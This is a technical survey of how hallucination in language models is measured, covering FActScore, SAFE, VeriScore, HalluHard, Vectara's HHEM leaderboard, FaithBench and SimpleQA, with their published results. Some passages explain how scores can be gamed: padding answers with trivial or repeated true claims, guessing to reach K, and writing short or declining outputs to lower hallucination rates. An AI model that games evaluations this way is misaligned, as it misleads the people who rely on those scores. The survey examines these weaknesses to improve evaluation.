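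Song and colleagues set K separately for each type of prompt, as the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the test, because adding a few wordy ones raises K and lowers the other models' recall. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 and a later version averaged 43.5, a drop they attribute to shorter answers, which went from 16 sentences to about 9.

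Recall in F1@K is also cruder than ordinary factual recall because it counts supported claims of any kind, without checking whether the answer includes the facts it should. An answer about a drug could omit the drug's most dangerous side effect and still get full recall.

F1@K can reward guessing. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, its score is $2S/(|A|+K)$. Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For example, an answer scoring 0.60 gains, on average, from any claim with more than a 30% chance of being supported. A model that pads its answers to reach K will also add more late facts, which Min and colleagues found to be the least accurate.

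SAFE's accuracy is less certain than its wide use suggests. Song and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues applied it to 38 topics but validated it only on FActScore's biographies. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's relevance check on 211 claims from five texts, it discarded 11% of them, and more than half of the discarded claims were relevant.

Fan and colleagues tested SAFE on harder material, using more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Two postgraduate students labelled the claims and then agreed on a final set of labels. SAFE matched these labels on 94.0% of judgments about whether a cited source existed, but on only 81.8% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. The students had agreed with each other on 92.5% of the support judgments before reaching a consensus. Ten answers are a small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that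 SAFE is less reliable than a person on technical claims.

### Splitting and padding

The same text can get a different FActScore if the evaluator splits it into claims differently. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied six splitting methods to biographies that 12 models had written of 500 people, using the same checker throughout. The table gives averages over the 12 models.

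| Splitting method | Claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE fact-checking dataset | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| Similar prompt with different instructions | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| Grammatical parser, with a model tidying the wording | 33.2 | 24.1% |
| Prompt with very finely split examples | 43.5 | 33.0% |

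The parser is the outlier. It turned the phrase "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil", and 14% of its claims were not in the original sentence. The other averages differ by only 2.3 points. The number of claims has no simple effect on the average, since the coarsest and finest splits give the same result.

Models with similar scores can change rank when the splitter changes. Alpaca 65B leads InstructGPT by 3.3 points with FActScore's prompt but trails it by 0.4 with the WiCE prompt. With the parser, even GPT-4 drops from first to third. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless it holds with another splitter.

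Wanner and colleagues compare splitters by counting the claims in each splitter's output that the original sentence supports. They call the average count per biography *DecompScore*. The finest splitter, whose examples follow Bertrand Russell's idea of breaking statements into single properties and relations, scores 42.3, and the WiCE prompt scores 20.0. DecompScore favours fine splitting by design, so it can't show that finer is better for every purpose. Their other recommendation, to check facts only after discarding claims that the original sentence doesn't make, is easier to accept, because otherwise the subject model is penalised for claims the splitter invented.

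A careful splitter may need little correction. *VetScore* (2026), a metric for answers to veterinary questions, includes a manual check of 120 split passages. The researchers found problems in 11, mostly minor. Correcting the splits changed the scores by an average of 0.07 in those 11 passages and 0.006 across all 120. Comparing scores that come from different splitting methods seems riskier than accepting the occasional mistakes of one good method.

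Padding is harder to deal with because the claims are true. A biography that states ten times that Joe Biden is human has a perfect FActScore. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions each of the open model Mistral 7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2, one to write biographies full of obvious statements and the other to repeat easy facts. Three of the four had far higher FActScores than Mistral's normal biographies. The GPT-2 version that repeated facts scored only 35.4%, perhaps because a model must know something about a person before it can repeat it.

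Their remedy, Core, is a filter that sits between splitting and checking. It starts with a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost anyone, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". Each claim $c$ then receives a weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

where $P(c \mid H)$ is the probability of the claim given those statements, estimated by a separate model. An obvious claim has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, while a specific one, such as a date of birth, has a high weight. Core then selects the claims with the highest total weight, subject to two conditions. No selected claim may follow from another, and a set share of them must follow from the original text. Only the selected claims go on to the checker.

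| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE precision | SAFE precision with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.68% | 70.3% | 0.35% |

Without the filter, the GPT-2 version trained on obvious statements appears to write far more factual biographies than the normal Mistral. Core corrects this and barely changes the scores of normal biographies. On medical questions, however, it lowered the normal score from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues had no human scores to compare with, so the experiment shows that Core resists padding, but not that its scores are more accurate.

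F1@K gives no protection against padding, because every empty claim counts as supported and so raises both recall and precision. Core matters most when someone trains a model to score well on the metric, but ordinary text can also contain duplicates. From one sentence about a museum, SAFE's splitter produced "Longwood House is a place", "Longwood House is a Napoleonic Museum" and two versions of the claim that it is among the best.

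### Sentences that no source can confirm

FActScore and SAFE are meant to check every statement in a response. This works for biographies, but other responses may include advice, opinions, hypothetical examples or figurative comparisons, which can count against the model because no encyclopedia will confirm them. For example, an explanation of why beetroot is red may describe a pigment as "like a superhero cape".

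VeriScore, a metric by Song and colleagues, extracts only *verifiable claims*. Each claim describes a single event or state, with enough detail about time, place or identity to make clear what it refers to. A model extracts claims from the answer one sentence at a time. It also sees the question and up to three sentences before and one after, so it can fill in names and dates as it extracts, which replaces SAFE's separate rewriting step. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, a judge reads up to ten results, and F1@K gives the final score.

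VeriScore's extraction step appears to work as intended. It extracted 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, but only 0.03 per sentence from GPT-4's short stories. Three annotators also compared its claims with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments (93%). They were choosing the list with the least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to minimize, so a preference for it is unsurprising, but the margin is still wide.

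VeriScore's checking step is weaker. Annotators read the search results for 320 claims and found that they supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for 42.2%. VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported", although the evidence contradicted only nine of those 144 claims. Song and colleagues then investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to check, and reading the full web pages confirmed one. Further searching on the other 12 produced only one weak contradiction. Most of VeriScore's unsupported claims are therefore ones that the search failed to settle, so reporting 100% minus its precision as a hallucination rate would be a mistake.

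*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5, but sets K to the median number of *supported* claims, whereas Song and colleagues counted all extracted claims. A lower K makes full recall easier to reach, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. VeriScore is also expensive to run. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 answers with commercial models, and trained open models to replace them. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a faster successor, which, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), uses a small trained model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass once it has the search results.

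### True facts, false story

Fact-by-fact scoring assumes that a text is true if each of its facts is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives a counterexample. Llama 2 wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has articles on two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each fact in the biography is true of somebody, so its FActScore is 100%, even though the man it describes never existed.

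Their repair, *D-FActScore*, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia subject who best fits each group and checks the whole group against that person's page. This lowered the score of a John Hemming biography that mixed three people from 100% to 71%. When annotators scored biographies by Llama 2 and another open model, Tulu 2, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore. The researchers deliberately chose names that several people share and gave the models search results that often covered more than one of them. Biographies that mix people will be rarer for a random list of names, but a chatbot that searches the web for a common name is in much the same situation.

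A text can also mislead by presenting true events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) describes a story in which Mike is violent, Amy leaves him and she later goes out with John. If the outing comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence, although every event did happen. The paper's test set, MontageLie, contains 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary, the researchers shuffled them, and the model wrote them up as a continuous story in the new order. Each summary got four versions, ranging from almost fully reversed to slightly out of order.

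The test measures faithfulness, since the evaluator compares each summary with the original episode or book. The result is the probability, as a percentage, that an evaluator scores a correct summary above a shuffled one, so 50 is chance. FActScore got 50.45. GPT-4o mini, which FActScore used for splitting and checking, got 64.23 when it judged the whole text at once, because splitting had removed the order of events. The researchers' own metric, DoveScore, checks that order as well as each fact. It outperforms the existing fine-grained methods by more than 8%, but the best of those scored only 56.63, so the problem is still largely unsolved.

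Links between facts can be false even when the facts are in the right order. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that Chuck Norris's win at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm the win and the reputation without establishing whether the win strengthened the reputation. Keeping the claim whole preserves the connection, but a longer claim is harder to verify.

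The same trade-off affects dates and conditions. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the sentence loses the date and the exclusion that make it correct. VeriScore keeps both in a single claim, so a wrong year would fail the whole claim even if the population figure were correct. Other metrics restore context more narrowly. SAFE replaces pronouns and similar references with what they refer to, while Molecular Facts and DnDScore add just enough context to identify the person or thing in question.

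TriQua stores the core statement and attaches each condition to it as a separate item. The checker receives the statement and its conditions together but marks each part right or wrong, and repeated parts count once. On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, TriQua's scores were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore, when both used the largest version of the open model Qwen3.5. The gain is consistent across five models but small, perhaps because biographies contain few conditions as important as the one about France.

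### Searching the web, and HalluHard

Wikipedia has no article on most people, court rulings or research papers, so SAFE and VeriScore search the whole web. For well-known subjects, searching only Wikipedia gives fairly similar results. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google search with a Wikipedia search on questions about 38 topics. The two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

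Even Google may not be enough for checking claims on specialised subjects, because SAFE and VeriScore read only the snippets on the results page. In one of Song and colleagues' cases, no snippet mentioned that Google maintains the software framework Angular, although a notice at the bottom of one of the pages did. A table or footnote in a research paper is even less likely to appear in a snippet. Fan and colleagues note that an ambiguous snippet can also seem to confirm a false claim.

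The HalluHard benchmark uses a judge that opens the sources the tested model cites. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model's first answer, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in all. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For the first three subjects, the judge extracts claims together with their citations and searches for evidence, in up to five rounds. It downloads the most promising web pages and PDFs and picks out the relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. Then it answers two questions:

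- **Reference:** does the cited source exist, with the details the model gave?
- **Content:** does the source support what the model said?

A claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Fan and colleagues illustrate the second kind of failure with a claim that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it specifies that answers should not change over time. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead reads the whole response and marks it as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

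These were the rates at launch in February 2026, for a selection of the 17 configurations in the test:

| Subject model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
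| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

Web search helped greatly with research and medicine, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report results for references and content separately, which shows what search does and doesn't fix.

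| Research questions | Reference fails | Content fails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, the models seldom invented a paper, but they often attributed claims to real papers that didn't contain them. One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A reader who checks only that the cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

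In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates also rose over the conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, hallucination rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

HalluHard fails a true claim if the model cites the wrong source for it, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the model's claims are false. The metric is closer to a measure of faithfulness to sources the model chose itself. The questions are also deliberately difficult. Half of the research questions, for instance, come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The GPT-5 family, by contrast, has rates as low as about 1% on the questions written for SAFE, even without web search.

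The judge also makes mistakes. On the ten answers that Fan and colleagues used to test SAFE, the judge matched the human labels on 97.0% of the reference judgments and 87.9% of the content judgments. The latter is higher than SAFE's 81.8% on content, but with about 120 claims, the difference is only seven or eight claims. All ten answers were about research, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is unknown.

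HalluHard also leaves the problem of short answers open because it reports no recall. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling five claims from each answer keeps models comparable regardless of how much they write. But a random sample only estimates precision, so a model that makes five safe claims will still score higher than one that makes the same five and adds twenty riskier ones.

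## Checking an answer against a supplied document with HHEM

HalluHard's judge has to find a source before it can check a claim. Checking is simpler when the evaluator already has the document, as with a summary of a news article or a chatbot that answers from a company's manuals. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) is a small classifier for these cases. It takes a document and a text based on it, and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how well the document supports the text. A text that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. HHEM measures faithfulness, so a true statement fails if the document does not support it.

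Vectara, the company behind HHEM, sells software that answers questions using its customers' documents. It also uses HHEM to run a public leaderboard of language models. Its announcement of the leaderboard's current edition ends by offering readers HHEM and a companion product that corrects hallucinations. Most of the evidence on HHEM's accuracy comes from Vectara's staff and their academic partners, although some of it is unflattering.

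### From entailment to hallucination

HHEM grew out of *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). A premise can entail a hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. "I visited Iowa" entails "I visited the United States", but "I visited the United States" leaves "I visited Iowa" open, because the visit could have been to another state. The first open version of HHEM started from DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model from Microsoft. Vectara's page for that version lists two standard collections of premise-hypothesis pairs, two fact-checking collections and a paraphrase collection.

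For hallucination detection, the document is the premise and the summary is the hypothesis. HHEM has only two labels, "consistent" and "hallucinated", so a summary that contradicts the document gets the same label as one that adds something to it. Vectara's documentation gives scores for some very short pairs:

| Document | Text to check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is in California | The speaker is in the United States | 0.647 |
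| The speaker is in the United States | The speaker is in California | 0.129 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg | 0.054 |
| The capital of France is Berlin | The capital of France is Paris | 0.011 |

HHEM classifies all four pairs correctly at a threshold of 0.5. The third pair uses the same words on both sides, so a program that only counted shared words would have passed it. The first score is surprisingly low, given that anyone in California is also in the United States. A threshold of 0.7 would label that sentence a hallucination, so a hallucination rate measured with HHEM depends on the threshold as well as on the model under test.

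Several versions exist, and people often call all of them "HHEM". These are the two open models and the commercial model that Vectara has used for its recent rankings:

| | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Anyone | Anyone | Vectara's customers |
| Built on | DeBERTa | Google's Flan-T5 | Undisclosed model |
| Input limit | 512 tokens | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
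| Languages | English | English | 11 |

Two other commercial versions, 2.0 and 2.1, appeared in 2024. Vectara's announcement of the second, *HHEM 2.1*, compares it with HHEM-1.0 on a passage about the film *Boyhood*. The passage gives the plot and the cast but not the director or the writers. A summary of it adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. HHEM-1.0 gave this summary an almost perfect score of 0.979, while HHEM-2.1 detected the additions and scored it 0.258. Linklater directed *Boyhood* but wrote it alone, so the first addition is true and the second is false. HHEM does not separate them because it gives the whole summary a single score.

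HHEM's main advantage over an LLM judge is speed. HHEM-2.1 takes about 0.6 seconds to check 4,096 tokens on a consumer graphics card, according to Vectara, while RAGAS, a method that can use GPT-4 to check an answer claim by claim, may take 35 seconds. The open HHEM models also have fixed weights, so a pair of texts will get the same score next year as today. Commercial LLM judges and Vectara's own commercial detector can change whenever their owners update them.

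### How the leaderboard works

The leaderboard turns HHEM scores into a hallucination rate for each language model in four steps:

1. Give the model an article and ask for a summary that uses only the information in it.
2. Set aside any response that declines the task.
3. Score each remaining summary against its article with HHEM.
4. Divide the number of summaries that score below 0.5 by the number of summaries scored.

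The current prompt limits the summary to 20% of the article's length and tells the model not to infer anything or use its own knowledge. It is therefore reasonable to count added information as a failure even when it is true.

The hallucination rate excludes articles that the model declined to summarise, which can make a cautious model look better than it is, as can also happen with FActScore. Vectara therefore publishes an *answer rate*, the share of articles that the model summarised, beside each hallucination rate. Its chart of the 25 best models at launch included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

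The older leaderboard treated any response of five words or fewer as a refusal, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and having a model answer from them.) This rule is easy to apply, but it misses long apologies, which then go to HHEM as if they were summaries. It also can't be the only method now, because the current prompt asks a model that cannot summarise an article to reply with a fixed seven-word sentence. The announcement of the new leaderboard doesn't explain how Vectara detects that sentence or its variants.

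The rate is the share of summaries, not claims, that are flagged, so long summaries are at a disadvantage. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported and errors are independent, a summary with 5 claims has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and a summary with 30 claims has a 26% chance. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length, which a reader should check before concluding that one model is less prone to unsupported claims than another.

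### Why the rates rose in late 2025

Until late 2025 the leaderboard used about 1,000 articles, with a median length of roughly 217 words. A quarter had 42 words or fewer. The articles were taken from existing research datasets, which drew on sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the *Daily Mail*. Some were designed to trick models. Bao and colleagues, who used the same articles for FaithBench, mention passages that combine facts about two unrelated people in the same profession to see whether a model will confuse them.

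In August 2025, the best models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* were too close together to rank. The leaders, which included one of Vectara's own models, had rates between 0.6% and 1.1%, or 6 to 11 flagged summaries on 1,000 articles. With that many articles, chance alone can move a rate of 1% by about 0.6 points in either direction.

The new set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are what Vectara considers complex, such as a reference manual explaining which pins control how a chip starts up. At launch the rates were much higher:

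| Model | Hallucination rate, new set |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B | Above 10% each |

These rates are a year old and do not cover models released since. The most capable models did not have the lowest rates, which surprised some people. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, ranked above Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out with some of the best reasoning results of its time but missed the top 25. Vectara did not explain this in its announcement. Reasoning models may draw more inferences from an article, which the prompt forbids, or may write longer summaries. A low rate is not evidence that a model knows much, since the document supplies all the facts.

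The old and new rates should not be compared directly, so the higher rates do not mean that models got worse in 2025. Vectara attributes the rise to the longer and harder articles, and within the new set, rates are higher for complex articles and tend to increase with length. But the prompt also changed, and the detector may have changed too. Tamber and colleagues describe the old leaderboard as running on HHEM-2.1-Open, whereas the new one uses Vectara's commercial model, which Vectara identifies in its documentation as HHEM-2.3. A detector that misses fewer hallucinations produces a higher rate for the same summaries.

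### How often HHEM is right

Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM and other detectors on four collections of summaries with human labels. AggreFact has summaries by models that predate ChatGPT. RAGTruth and TofuEval have summaries by models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, and the study used only the meeting summaries from TofuEval. FaithBench has summaries by ten models from 2024. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy in percent when it judges a whole summary at once. Random guessing would score 50.

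| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| o3-mini, FACTS Grounding prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| o3-mini, step-by-step prompt | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o, FACTS Grounding prompt | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
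| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |

No detector averaged above 78%. HHEM-2.1-Open averaged about 12 points below the best prompted model, but it is the smallest detector in the comparison, with 110 million parameters. Its average is slightly higher than those of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Bespoke-MiniCheck, the only specially trained detector to beat it on whole summaries, is over 60 times its size.

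HHEM-2.1-Open's 64.4% on RAGTruth may be higher than it would score on unfamiliar material of the same kind, because Vectara trained it partly on RAGTruth's training set. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues chose articles whose summaries five detectors disagreed about, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt. When two detectors disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong, so this selection tends to lower the scores of the detectors that took part. This partly explains the FaithBench lead of o3-mini, which was not one of the five.

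The two HHEM rows also show how quickly a detector can become outdated. HHEM-1.0 does better than the other version on AggreFact's older summaries but scores close to chance on RAGTruth's newer ones. All four collections are at least two years old, so even the best figures in the table may not hold for summaries by current models.

HHEM-2.1-Open errs mostly by missing hallucinations, which its balanced accuracy doesn't show. Vectara reports that it caught only 31.9% of the hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth, and that 75.6% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated. Together with its balanced accuracy, these figures imply that people found hallucinations in about 23% of the summaries, while HHEM flagged fewer than 10%. On FaithBench, its balanced accuracy and F1 imply that it caught roughly 8% of the hallucinated summaries and passed about 97% of the sound ones. HHEM-2.1-Open is usually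 right when it flags a summary, but a pass is weak evidence that the summary is sound.

Splitting the summary into claims before scoring, as FActScore does, helps in some cases. It raised HHEM-2.1-Open's score from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench but lowered it from 69.4% to 60.9% on TofuEval. The average over the four collections rose by only 1.3 points, which hardly justifies running a 70-billion-parameter model to split text for such a small detector. Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, an LLM judge that sees human-labelled summaries of the same article.

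Vectara's commercial detector seems to be considerably better. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.3 with HHEM-2.1-Open after dividing each dataset by document length. On RAGTruth's summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated ones in every length group, while the open model never caught more than 37.7%. More than half of the hallucinated summaries got a passing score from the open model. The comparison is also an advertisement for the paid product, and Vectara doesn't state whether HHEM-2.3 trained on RAGTruth, as the open model did. TofuEval may be a fairer test, and there the gap is smaller:

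| Balanced accuracy on TofuEval | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Media interviews, shorter documents | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| Media interviews, longer documents | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| Meetings, shorter documents | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| Meetings, longer documents | 78.6% | 86.0% |

The open model accepts documents of any length, but it did worse on interviews longer than 4,608 characters (roughly 750 words), perhaps because Google trained its base model mainly on short texts. On meetings, both detectors did better with documents above that length, so length alone does not explain the results. The longest articles on the new leaderboard have around 24,000 words, and these tests are weak evidence of how HHEM-2.3 performs on them.

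The results for meetings also give a rough idea of how far to trust the leaderboard's rates. HHEM-2.3 caught 59% of the hallucinated summaries of shorter documents and 73% of those of longer ones. Its balanced accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 3% and 1% of the sound summaries, respectively. If the same error rates applied to the leaderboard, a model that never hallucinated would still get a rate of 1% to 3%. Much of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% could then be false alarms, while the models above 10% would probably have true rates higher than the published ones. An evaluator with enough human labels could correct for both missed hallucinations and false alarms, but Vectara publishes uncorrected rates. Outsiders cannot label the summaries because the articles are private.

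### FaithBench and the problem of true additions

FaithBench is the most useful of the four collections for deciding what HHEM *ought* to flag, because its labels distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators mark suspect passages in 660 summaries, ten for each of 66 articles. (A later edition has 75 articles.) Each passage got one of three labels:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that contradicts the article, or that neither the article nor general knowledge supports.
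- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that general knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- **Questionable:** a borderline case, where the answer may depend on whom one asks.

Each summary gets the most severe label given to any of its passages. From most to least severe, the labels are unwanted, questionable and benign. A summary with no marked passages is labeled consistent.

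The annotators agreed fairly well when telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure closely related to Cohen's kappa) of 0.748. Alpha fell to 0.58 for three classes (unwanted, questionable, and everything else). Both values were calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. If specialists still disagree this much about borderline cases, some of HHEM's apparent errors on similar summaries are matters of opinion.

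The table shows the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated under increasingly strict standards. The last column shows the model's rank among these ten on Vectara's leaderboard at the time.

| Subject model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign | Leaderboard position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% | 2 |
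| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 59.0% | 65.6% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 70.5% | 80.3% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.5% | 75.4% | 83.6% | 7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 63.9% | 73.8% | 78.7% | 8 |
| Command R | 73.8% | 83.6% | 93.4% | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.9% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet loses the most under the strictest standard because the worst fault in about a fifth of its summaries was a benign addition. Phi-3 mini rises from seventh to fifth. HHEM is meant to flag every unsupported statement, so a leaderboard based on it applies the strictest standard. A model that often adds helpful background will therefore look less reliable than one that makes up slightly more but adds less background. Such a ranking is more useful for choosing a model to summarize contracts than one to explain news stories.

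The last column supports the leaderboard, although the accuracy figures do not. It ranks the ten models in the same order as the human annotations in the "plus questionable" column, except that three pairs of neighbours are swapped. HHEM was close to chance on individual FaithBench summaries. The rankings may still agree because the leaderboard also covers easier articles, on which HHEM is more accurate, and a model that hallucinates more on hard articles also does so on easy ones. However, the ten models' rates of unwanted hallucination ranged widely, from 39% to 74%, so the agreement is no reason to trust a difference of one or two points between two current models.

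### False documents, missing facts and serious errors

HHEM treats the document as true. If a company's chatbot retrieves an outdated manual and repeats an old safety limit, the answer should pass, and an answer with the correct new limit should fail. The document may also contain contradictions. During a trial run for FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found many articles that were inconsistent because of faults in the datasets they came from. During the main labelling, they found others with image captions or advertisements mixed into the text, and they removed both kinds from FaithBench. An evaluator who uses HHEM on a company's own documents should check them for the same faults first, because the score cannot reveal them.

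HHEM also does not penalise omissions, so a model can lower its hallucination rate on the leaderboard by writing short, safe summaries, much as it can raise its FActScore by writing short biographies. The average summary length can suggest that this is happening, but it does not show whether the missing facts were important.

The score also does not measure how serious an error is. A summary counts as one hallucination whether it contains a wrong dose, a slightly wrong job title or ten errors. A lower score does not mean a worse error. The harmless correction from Berlin to Paris scored 0.011, while the summary that gave *Boyhood* a false co-writer scored 0.258. To find out whether a model with a 10% hallucination rate makes dangerous or trivial mistakes, someone has to read the flagged summaries and a sample of those that passed.

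## Scoring short answers when the model may decline

Short questions with one reference answer test a model's factuality. The evaluator writes down the answer before any model sees the question, so the judge only has to compare two short pieces of text. FActScore, by contrast, has to split an answer into facts and look each one up, and HHEM needs a document to check against. Short answers also make declined questions easier to count, because a reply of a few words usually either contains an answer or doesn't.

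Short-answer tests measure only part of hallucination. They leave out questions that call for advice, an explanation or a view on a disputed matter, because these have no single answer. A model that gives the right date when asked for it may still get that date wrong halfway through a biography. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. (The first author, Jason Wei, is not the Wei behind SAFE.) The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives one reason to doubt that it does. In HalluHard, models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more room for error, and a test that accepts only a name or a date cannot detect this effect.

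### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote the questions, and each had to have a single right answer that stays the same over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would fail because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the question would have to specify "which city" or "which company". A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

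The trainers also saw four responses from OpenAI's models to each question and could keep the question only if at least one response was incorrect. SimpleQA's error rates therefore apply to hard questions and are a poor guide to how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user.

An LLM judge compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

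- **Correct:** the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, such as "Wout Weghorst".
- **Incorrect:** the response contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge. Naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect.
- **Not attempted:** the response lacks the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it, such as "I don't know the answer to that question".

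These were some of the scores in 2024, in percent:

| Subject model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
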